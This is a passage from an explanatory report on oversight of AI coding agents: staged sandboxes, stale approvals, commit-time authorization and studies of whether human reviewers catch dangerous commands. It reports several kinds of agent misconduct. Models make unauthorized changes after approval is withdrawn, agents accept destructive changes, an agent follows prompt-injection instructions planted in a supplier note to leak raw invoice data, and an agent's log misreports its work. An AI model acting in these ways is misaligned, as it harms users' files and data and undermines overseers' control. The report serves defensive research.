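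With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 projects. It succeeded with two of the three compiled programs, which suggests that it didn't need to understand a program if it could see its effects. Without YoloFS, it failed to prevent the damage in ten projects. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before continuing.

In the other three projects, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a repair tool reset two configuration files. YoloFS kept all these changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them.

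However, a program rather than a user operated the agents and answered their prompts according to a fixed policy. The experiment shows that agents can correct some of their own mistakes when they see the effects, and that the original files stay intact until someone decides whether to accept the changes. It didn't test whether people would have caught the three remaining cases, in which the changes looked plausible enough to convince the agent and might well convince a tired reviewer.

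The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. A real build can change thousands of files, many of them temporary. Every project also contained real damage, so the results don't show how often an agent would undo a surprising change that the user wanted.

A second experiment tested whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. It used 112 tasks, each with a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file. Some paths were inside the project, some were outside it, and some led through links. The controlling program allowed every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

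| Setup | Tasks completed correctly | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of interactions with Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Codex needed equally few, because its sandbox lets commands change the project and it asks for approval only when a command has to run outside the sandbox. The advantage of YoloFS over Codex is that it shows the effects of each command and can undo changes inside the project, where Codex's sandbox doesn't prevent damage.

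The count also leaves out the final review, because the study counted only the points where an agent couldn't continue without the user. A separate review after every task would have raised the YoloFS figure from 0.4 to as much as 1.4. One review would cover many operations, but it would take much longer than answering a simple prompt.

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) reports an even larger drop in prompts for another system, which asks for approval when an agent commits its staged work. Of 28,087 tool calls in logs of 52 real sessions, 53.31% led to a prompt if the system asked before each change, compared with 1.12% with staging. Zhao estimates the time saved by assuming that every prompt takes five seconds, which may be realistic for a familiar command but is surely too short for reviewing all the changes from a session.

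### Changes to the real files while a copy waits

If Ana edits a file while the agent's changes to it are staged, committing the agent's version could overwrite her edit.

The system in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) prevents this by making the original read-only while staged versions exist. It lets several agents try different solutions in parallel and keeps the first one that succeeds. The restriction suits that purpose better than it suits a person who wants to keep editing. Aegis OS instead compares the version the agent started from, the agent's version and the current version. It combines edits to different lines and reports a conflict if both sides changed the same lines. Combined edits can still break the program, so Aegis OS can also run a test before it changes the real files.

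An undo tool gives less protection than a staged copy. Docs.rs' *oops-sh 0.2.0* describes a program that can reverse a command's changes to the current folder. On a Mac, the command changes the real files, and a service such as Dropbox or iCloud may copy those changes to other devices before the user reverses them.

### Effects that a staged copy doesn't hold back

A command run in a staged copy can still send an email, publish a Git branch or charge a credit card. Discarding the copy's file changes doesn't undo these actions. It also doesn't undo changes to a remote database, because the command makes them over the network. A transaction would let you roll back those database changes only if the script left it open, and most scripts commit their own changes.

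try can disable the network completely, but then a command such as `npm install` can't download anything, and the trial stops early. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox that can preview, commit or discard changes to files but not network effects. They suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the staged work. This could work for a notification, where the program hardly needs the answer. It is much harder for a payment, because the script may need the confirmation number before it can continue.

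An empty list of changes can mislead, as in the port 3000 example. `try` hides outside processes from the command it runs, so in `try sh -c 'kill $(lsof -ti :3000)'`, `lsof` should find neither the development server nor the browser, and `kill` stops nothing. The list of changed files is empty, although the same command outside `try` would stop both programs. YoloFS stages only files, so under YoloFS the command would most likely stop both programs immediately. For processes, the read-only lookup with `lsof -i :3000` is safer and more informative than a trial run.

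For some commands, a staged copy can hold back only some of the effects. Suppose a script adds a column to a remote database and then writes a local file recording the change. If Ana discards the staged changes, the record disappears but the new column stays, and the next run may try to add the column again. Discarding all the staged changes here can leave the project in a worse state than accepting them all.

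Reading a secret also can't be undone once a program has sent it elsewhere. YoloFS can prompt the user before the read, but it doesn't control what the program does with the contents. If Ana allows a deployment tool to read a password, malicious code in the tool could send it to an attacker.

Accepting a staged file can also have effects later. A changed Makefile does nothing until someone runs `make`, and a script in `.git/hooks` may run at the next commit. In a list of 40 modified files, such a change looks as harmless as a spelling fix. Aegis OS checks these files separately when an agent commits its work.

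## Keeping the executed target the same as the approved one

A preview describes the machine at one moment, and the command runs later. If a file, process or branch changes in between, the computer can act on a different target from the one the reviewer approved. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Ordinary activity on the machine can cause it, even without an attacker.

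Suppose the harness lists the build folder just before lunch and asks Ana to approve `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`.

| Time | What happens | Files in the folder |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The harness shows Ana the prompt and a list of two files | `app.js`, `index.html` |
| 12:05 | Ana goes to lunch without answering | `app.js`, `index.html` |
| 12:20 | Another of her programs saves a report there | `app.js`, `index.html`, `sales.csv` |
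| 12:45 | Ana reads the list and approves | `app.js`, `index.html`, `sales.csv` |
| 12:45 | Bash expands the asterisk and `rm` deletes what it matches | None |

The list was correct at 12:00, but Ana still lost a file that wasn't on it. If a harness waits indefinitely for an answer, hours can pass between listing the files and running the command.

Process numbers and branches cause the same problem. Linux assigns process numbers in rising order and starts again from low numbers after reaching a maximum. If the development server crashes while a prompt for `kill 4121` is open, Linux can later assign 4121 to a backup program. This is unlikely within an hour on a quiet machine. A busy shared branch is a more realistic worry. A colleague may add a commit at any time, and a forced push that Ana approved a minute earlier would then remove that commit from the branch.

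### What the computer can compare at execution

| Remedy | What the computer compares when the command runs | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Literal file names in place of the wildcard | Nothing | What those names lead to |
| Commit hash or image digest | The content against its hash | Where the content goes |
| Conditional push | The server's branch against an expected commit | The commits Ana sends, if she names them by branch |
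| Saved Terraform plan | Terraform's latest records against those behind the plan | Resources that someone changed outside Terraform |
| Approval with an expiry time | The approval's age against a limit | Anything, until the limit |
| New preview just before execution | The new preview against the approved one | Anything in the last few milliseconds |

If the harness had replaced the asterisk with the two literal paths, `sales.csv` would not have been deleted. Literal paths keep the list from changing, but what is stored at each path can still change. If the list includes a folder called `assets`, `rm -rf` also deletes any file added to `assets` after the preview. For processes, a harness can record the start time along with the process number and check that both still match before it sends the signal. Linux also lets a program open a handle to a particular process. If the harness opens the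 handle, checks that it refers to the approved process and then signals through it, the signal can't reach a later process with the same number.

A commit hash is a stronger kind of name because Git computes it from the commit's content and history, so nobody can make it refer to a different commit. Image digests work the same way. A command that deploys an image by its digest instead of the tag `latest` will deploy the version the reviewer saw, though it may still deploy it to the wrong cluster.

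Some operations take an expected value and go ahead only if it still holds. Git's manual describes the case of a developer who rewrites commits that are already on the server. A plain `--force` would erase anything a colleague had added in the meantime. Ana's agent could propose this instead:

`git push --force-with-lease=feature:a1b2c3d origin 9f8e7d6:feature`

The command moves the server's `feature` branch to commit `9f8e7d6` only if that branch is still at `a1b2c3d`. If the prompt showed Ana both commits, the push either does what she approved or fails. Naming the new commit by its hash also matters, because the expected value, `a1b2c3d`, protects only against changes on the server.

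The shorter form, `--force-with-lease` alone, is much weaker. It compares the server's branch with the local record of that branch, which `git fetch` updates. Some editors run `git fetch` in the background, and an agent may run it too. The comparison can then succeed even though the branch contains a colleague's commit that Ana has never seen. Adding `--force` switches the check off, according to the manual.

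Terraform makes a similar comparison for a whole set of cloud resources. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, on the forum of Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, explains that each version of Terraform's records has a lineage, which stays the same for the life of those records, and a serial number, which rises with every change. A saved plan contains both, and Terraform applies it only if both match the latest values. A run that changes nothing doesn't raise the serial number, so it shouldn't make a plan stale. The configuration has to match as well. An error message that Satish B (2026) posted in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply* shows Terraform rejecting a plan because the selected versions of outside components had changed.

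These checks cover only what Terraform records. If a colleague resizes a server through the cloud provider's website, the serial number stays the same and Terraform accepts the old plan.

### How long an approval should last

An expiry time is the simplest remedy. With a limit of ten minutes, Ana's approval at 12:45 would have come too late, and the harness would have made a new list. But a limit doesn't help if a file arrives one minute after the list is made.

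Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals go out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. There was no attacker. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become wrong eight simulator steps later. The researchers then gave each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime ≈ distance to the safety limit ÷ average recent change per step

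For example, if the limit for lost data is 10%, the current loss is 6%, and the loss has been changing by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. Setting the duration this way reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, it did not worsen performance, whereas a fixed deadline lowered the average performance score from −960 to −1,200 because it also rejected approvals that were still valid.

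The formula doesn't carry over well to files and branches. The amount of lost data moves gradually towards a limit, but a file is either in the folder or not, and nothing measurable warns that it is about to appear. For most shell commands, comparing the target again is better than estimating how long it will stay the same. The more general proposal by Shraga and colleagues is still useful. They argue that an approval should come with a record of what the reviewer saw and when, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and a fallback. For a deletion, the fallback can be to do nothing and ask again. Stopping is riskier halfway through moving a database, because it may leave customers without a working system.

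### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a general rule for the moment when a change becomes permanent, called the commit. (The word is broader here than in Git.) At that moment, the service making the change must have a complete justification for it:

- The approval is still live, so nobody has withdrawn it.
- The facts behind it, such as a file's version, are still true.
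- The action is exactly the one that the approval covers, including its target and contents.
- Any steps that had to come first are finished, and nobody has cancelled this part of the task.

A single justification must meet all the conditions. Suppose Ana approves closing a support ticket at version 7. The customer then adds a comment, creating version 8. A colleague approves closing version 8 but later withdraws that approval. Ana's approval is still live, and the colleague's refers to the current version, so a program that checks the conditions separately could find each one met by one approval or the other, even though nobody currently approves closing version 8. Santos-Grueiro's rule rejects the action because Ana's approval is for an outdated version and the colleague's is no longer live.

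The service also has to do the check and the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the facts can still change in the short gap between them. In tests on three services, a separate recheck before the change let through 9 of 12 unauthorized actions, including all three in which something changed after the recheck. Checking the full rule inside the operation stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorized actions.

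To show that the problem occurs in real products, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories that the developers of Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent, had published for flaws they had fixed. In five of them, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script or the folder a link led to. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. Some prompts left out part of the command, and some saved approvals applied in a different directory or on a different machine from the one the user had approved.

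An exact identifier protects the user only if the program uses it. In one of the 12 cases, a user could approve a Claude Code plugin at a particular commit and get a different one. The fixed version compares the commit it fetched with the approved hash.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose cases that fit the definition, so the 12-to-5 split doesn't measure how common each failure is. Still, a harness should probably guard against more than delays, because running the command immediately after approval would not have prevented the failure in those 12 cases.

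Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice when an approval lapses. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each task, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The model received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs in which the model finished the task with an unauthorized change.

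| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for a change. Even a model that always checks can't react to a change that happens after its last check.

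The approval feature in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, runs an approved call without checking again whether the approval or the facts have changed. In 23 runs where something changed while the approval was pending, LangChain made all 28 of the resulting unauthorized changes, and the model had no turn in which to stop them. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the same situations produced no unauthorized changes.

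A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In a set of coding tasks, the agents lost permission to publish to the live system but could still publish to a test system. After the check refused the live release, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond, on average, to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

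Machine-checked proofs confirm that the rule holds for every change that goes through the check, if the policy lists every relevant fact. Shell commands often make changes that don't go through the check. A ticket service can refuse an outdated request as part of the update, but `rm` has no option to delete a file only if it is still the one Ana saw. A harness can compare the files just before it starts `rm`, which shortens the gap from Ana's lunch break to a few milliseconds, but the file can still change in that time.

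### Recording the recipient and the amount

For payments and messages, a short record can hold most of what the user needs to approve. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for agents that use a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the recipient and amount from the form, not from the button's label or the model's description. The browser shows them on a card outside the web page, with refusal as the default. If the user approves, the browser records both values and compares them with the outgoing request. If they differ, the browser cancels the action and shows the card again.

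The tests of this method covered 13 harmful scenarios and 11 legitimate tasks with five models. Without any confirmation, the harmful action succeeded in 78% of runs. With a confirmation based on the button's label, it still succeeded in 72%. With the card, the harmful action never succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without confirmation. The card didn't wrongly block any legitimate task. In a scenario where the recipient changed after approval, the final comparison stopped the payment.

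These results depend on a simulated user who refused every action the card marked as high risk. A hurried person might approve some of them. The comparison after approval is less affected by this, because it doesn't rely on the user noticing anything.

### The precedent in EU payment law

European banks have had to do something similar for years, which Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls dynamic linking. When a customer authorises an online payment, the bank must tell them the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates it. The bank may accept each code only once. If Ana approves €40 to a bookshop, nobody can use her code to send €400 to the bookshop or €40 to someone else.

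The regulation allows broader approvals within stated limits. A customer can approve a batch of payments with a code tied to the total and the listed payees. Banks may also skip the procedure for payees on a list the customer has approved, for later payments in a series with the same payee and amount, and for some payments of up to €30. These exemptions resemble a coding agent's saved rules, but they limit amounts and recipients, whereas a saved rule such as `npm test *` limits the text of the command.

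Dynamic linking can't help someone tricked into approving the wrong payee, because the payment matches the approval. The EU is addressing part of that problem separately. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that new rules would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, with a final vote in Parliament due on 14 December 2026. The same reform would repeal the directive Article 5 is based on, according to the Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026).

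### Which differences should matter

The strictest policy would ask for approval again after any change, but it would interrupt people over details they don't care about, and people who see many nearly identical prompts may stop reading them. In the LangChain tests, Santos-Grueiro tied each approval to the version of a whole ticket. Changes to a field that the agent had never read then caused 16 refusals across the five models. When a model made two approved changes to the same ticket, the first raised the version number, which invalidated the approval for the second. Terraform's serial number has the same drawback, since a change to one server makes a saved plan for an unrelated database stale.

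Narrower comparisons can avoid much of this. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a counter covering a whole service blocked nine harmless actions, while a comparison limited to the facts relevant to each action allowed all nine. Irshad and colleagues ignore capital letters and spaces when they compare recipients. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* also lets banks include only a meaningful part of the account number in a code, as long as a change of payee still invalidates the code.

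Which differences a harness can safely ignore depends on the action. Capital letters rarely matter in an email address, but on Linux `Build` and `build` are different folders. It is harder to choose which environment variables to compare. `PATH` determines which program the shell runs for the command `node`, while `OLDPWD` holds the previous directory and changes whenever someone moves between folders. A harness that compares every variable would keep asking Ana for approval, but one that compares only `BUILD_DIR` could run a different program from the one she expected.

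A reasonable rule is for the harness to ask again when the new target might fall outside the limits the reviewer accepted. If Ana agreed to lose anything her build tool can recreate, the harness shouldn't ask again about another compiled file in the folder. It should ask about `sales.csv`, because the build tool didn't make it, and it should ask if the folder's real path changes, even if the file names stay the same. To apply this rule, the harness needs a record of why Ana accepted the original list, not just the file names.

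## Whether previews make people better reviewers

A preview is useful only if people make better decisions with it. If the prompt for `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` lists the files the command would delete, and Ana refuses because she sees her documents there, the preview has worked. But it hasn't helped if the longer prompt also leads her to refuse harmless clean-ups, or if she still clicks "yes" as quickly as before.

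A good test includes both harmful and harmless proposals and reports the share of each that people approve. The unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful proposals approved, isn't enough by itself because someone who refuses everything gets a perfect score of 0%. Subtracting it from the approval rate for harmless proposals gives a simple measure of how well people tell the two apart. The difference is 100 percentage points for a perfect reviewer and about zero for someone who ignores what the approval prompt contains.

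The test also has to control the facts that people see. If one group gets a list of files in a clear layout and the other gets only the command, the first group could do better because of the list or because of the layout. Researchers have to give both groups the same facts to separate the two effects.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people review a shell command better when they also see its resolved targets. The closest evidence comes from office tasks and cryptocurrency payments.

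### Four versions of an approval prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval interface designed for actions that look harmless until the reviewer connects them with earlier steps. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name isn't suspicious.

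The interface follows four design principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The prompt quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted recorder, not from the agent's description, and the system checks them again if they change after the review.
- **Compose the consequence.** A short statement combines the proposed action with the earlier steps that matter.
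- **Keep every claim checkable.** The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

In the invoice example, the reviewer can see from the prompt that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the auditor would receive it, but still has to work out that this breaks the user's restriction.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, six about harmful proposals and six about harmless ones. The 960 decisions covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. The log and the Ledger contained the same facts.

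| What the reviewer saw | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Gap | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 seconds |
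| The Ledger, with the same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 33.2 seconds |

People with the plain description approved more than half of the harmful proposals. The gap between approvals of harmless and harmful proposals widened with each version, so the improvement didn't come only from refusing more often. But people became slightly more cautious about harmless proposals, and they took about twice as long with the Ledger as with the plain description.

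The evidence for giving reviewers more facts is stronger than the evidence for arranging facts differently. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the Ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The reduction from the plain description to the log was much larger, at 22.5 points. Treating every decision as independent gives a rough range of 10 to 35 points, but the true range is wider because each person made 12 decisions. The researchers didn't preregister an analysis plan, and they describe the results as exploratory.

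The change most relevant to shell commands is adding exact arguments, and the evidence for it is rather weak. Unsafe approvals fell by 11.7 points, but the same rough calculation gives a range of about −1 to 24 for that drop. Exact arguments also don't always show the resolved target. An email's arguments include the recipient's address, which is the actual target, but a shell tool's argument is the command text, such as `kill $(lsof -ti :3000)`, which approval prompts already show. Adding "Firefox, process 95655" would give the reviewer a kind of information that this study's second interface didn't include.

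The Ledger helped more with some kinds of harmful proposals than with others. In tasks with 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 harmful proposals with the Ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to convey such a chain. These groups are small and overlap, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

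Half of the proposals in the study were harmful, which is far more than reviewers should see at work. If 10 in every 1,000 were harmful and people approved the same shares as in the study, those using the plain description would approve five or six harmful proposals and refuse about 82 harmless ones. With the Ledger, they would approve two or three harmful proposals and refuse about 140 harmless ones. The Ledger would stop about three more harmful actions, but it would also add 58 refusals of harmless ones and more than four hours of reading. That is worthwhile if the actions are bank transfers, but not if they are mostly test runs.

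### Explanations in cryptocurrency wallets

Cryptocurrency wallets are a closer parallel to indirect commands. A wallet is a program that holds the secret keys to someone's digital money and asks the user to sign a request before moving any of it or letting another program do so. The request often appears as a long string of digits and letters or as a block of structured data, so the user can read all of it and still not know what signing will do.

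In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) built a simulated wallet and asked people to sign or reject six requests. One group saw an imitation of MetaMask, a widely used wallet. The other group also saw a plain-language summary, an explanation and colours indicating the risk. The two high-risk requests were a phishing attempt and an "unlimited approval", which allows another program to take any amount of a token.

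In *TxSum*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed 20 active users five transactions from real attacks and five harmless ones of similar complexity. Half saw only the raw details on a website for inspecting transactions. The others also saw explanations by MATEX, a group of language models that drafts a summary and checks it against the record of what the transaction did.

| Study | What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Gap |
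|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Duan | Ordinary wallet | 34.6% | 59.6% | 25.0 points |
| Qin and Duan | With explanations and risk colours | 13.8% | 89.3% | 75.5 points |
| Peng and colleagues | Raw details | 64% | 88% | 24 points |
| Peng and colleagues | With explanations | 12% | 92% | 80 points |

(The figures for Qin and Duan are averages of the two high-risk and the two low-risk requests.)

In both studies, people with explanations approved fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. The Ledger study did not find both benefits, probably because its harmless proposals already looked harmless. With the ordinary wallet, people refused about four in ten of the low-risk requests, so an explanation could prevent many needless refusals. Developers seldom refuse harmless shell commands, so a preview could prevent fewer needless refusals there.

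The effect would probably be smaller at a shell prompt, because Qin and Duan's study partly measures whether people obey a warning. Their display marked the unlimited approval in red. The colours and explanations may also have made people too cautious in places. Approvals of a token-swap request, which the researchers rated as medium risk, fell from 73.1% to 51.0%. The sample size is also uncertain. The paper reports 64 people per group, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and several of its statistical tests use about 103 people in total.

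The study by Peng and colleagues had only ten people per group, although leaving out any one person or transaction didn't change the main result. The explanations could also name the danger, which gave people more help than a bare list of effects would. Even with explanations, people rejected 88% of the attacks but correctly identified the threat in only 72%, so some seem to have rejected attacks without understanding why they were dangerous.

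The explanations also relied on a complete record of each transaction, which exists only after the transaction has run or a program has simulated it. For files, a trial run on a staged copy provides such a record. In both studies, participants risked no real money by approving an attack.

### Faster checks, but not better ones

A clearer display can also make people more confident without helping them find more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the finished work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The twelve participants worked for a large technology company and knew how to use agents. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer.

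For four of the answers, they saw the agent's usual record, with its actions and screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links to the evidence for each. For example, the agent might have assumed that a family visiting an aquarium doesn't qualify for the discount for local residents.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement came entirely from right answers that they no longer rejected by mistake. In approval-test terms, the unsafe approval rate stayed at 46% with the new display.

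Participants spotted errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the old one. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old display. This matters because people who feel sure have little reason to look further.

One likely cause is that the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. The Ledger took its facts from a separate recorder, and a file list from Bash doesn't depend on the model's reasoning either. That could explain why the two studies had different results, but so could the tasks. Participants in the browser study could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit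 of the new display.

The team's earlier sessions with the same agent suggest something similar. In one, the agent's log recorded that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. In another set of tests, people often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable. A reviewer who sees only `npm test` and the description "Run the test suite" similarly has a plausible account of the command but can't see what it will run.

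In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues asked 17 people, mostly students, to judge Python code written by a model. For eight of them, the editor ran the code and continuously showed the values of its variables next to each line. The other nine had to press a button to run the code and saw only its output.

All six failed checks occurred among the nine people without the live display. In three cases someone accepted faulty code, and in the other three someone ran out of time before working out which suggestions were correct. This suggests that live values can reduce both misplaced trust and needless doubt, but on each of the two tasks, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five. One participant chose a faulty suggestion partly because of a code comment that wrongly described ties as settled in alphabetical order.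 Running the code on the right input would have revealed the error.

*ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) applies the same idea to shell scripts. It describes an editor display that reruns a script whenever the user saves it and shows the output and file changes of each command. The script works on an overlay of the files, much as it does with try. Seven people with at least a year of shell experience tried the display, and all seven rated both the line-by-line feedback and the protected files 5 out of 5 for helpfulness.

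One of their tasks closely resembles Ana's clean-up command. A script deletes the folders of the users named in a text file, but the file contains a blank line, so one of the names is empty. The study had no comparison group and did not count the errors that people caught or missed. The researchers chose simple tasks that suited the tool, and they acknowledge that recruiting through social media probably attracted people who already liked the idea. The study is good evidence that experienced users want such previews, but it does not show whether previews improve their decisions.

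One participant was also more confident than the prototype's protection justified, saying the safe environment made them comfortable "just wildly trying things". The prototype ran on a Mac, where its protection covered only relative paths, so a script that deleted files by absolute path would have deleted the real ones. Horowitz and Heer say this gap rules out ordinary use until someone fixes it.

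### Reviewing a plan

A person can also review an agent's plan before it proposes any commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and suggests that they look at plans more critically. That may be true, since a plan is a few sentences about the user's own goals and appears once, while a command may follow dozens of others.

A rejection rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review unless we know how many proposals deserved rejection. People often reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they found something dangerous. A 3% rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of them.

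*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied plan review by letting participants edit an agent's plan before the agent turned each step into an action with specific values. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it as finding that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. A plan also usually doesn't specify the exact target. Ana could agree with the step "clear the old build output" and still lose her documents because a variable was empty.

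### People who don't read the prompt

Participants in the experiments on the Ledger and on wallets only had to judge requests, but at work, prompts interrupt people who are trying to get something else done. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" many times gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic published the largest study of this in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

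Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). As Willison points out, it would still have let 11% through. The testers refused only six of those, so using both reviewers would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation, and it fits findings about security warnings from long before coding agents existed.

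Hossain and colleagues summarise some of that history. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users noticed or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings is more encouraging, because it found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design. None of this work involved a stream of commands from an agent, so it is useful for deciding what to test but can't be used to predict the results.

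The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review badly. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. It also gives no figures for the harmless commands that the testers or auto mode refused in the study, so we can't calculate a gap for either.

The setting may have mattered even more. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have read the command and reasonably decided that it couldn't hurt anything important. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Developers working on their own machines could do better or worse than 13.6%, but that figure would have to be very far off to be consistent with careful review.

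The result is a particular problem for previews because the danger was already visible in the text of the command, with no variable to look up. A list of the affected files would have helped someone who clicked without reading only if it looked different enough from an ordinary prompt to make that person stop. The study didn't test whether a list like that would work.

Many people never see a prompt. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

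Evidence from outside the company supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully review most of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to say this (61%) than the rest (67%).

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though they suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

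One result in the survey favours previews. Developers who inspect diffs of an agent's code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without checking them, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues think a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people both read diffs and take more care with commands. All of these figures are self-reported, and few people know exactly how closely they read.

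Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined an action depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences and the time they had. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. This is a particular concern with saved rules.

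Asking users for approval less often may not solve the problem, even if fatigue is the cause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group answered a prompt for every action and let 40.3% of the excessive ones through.

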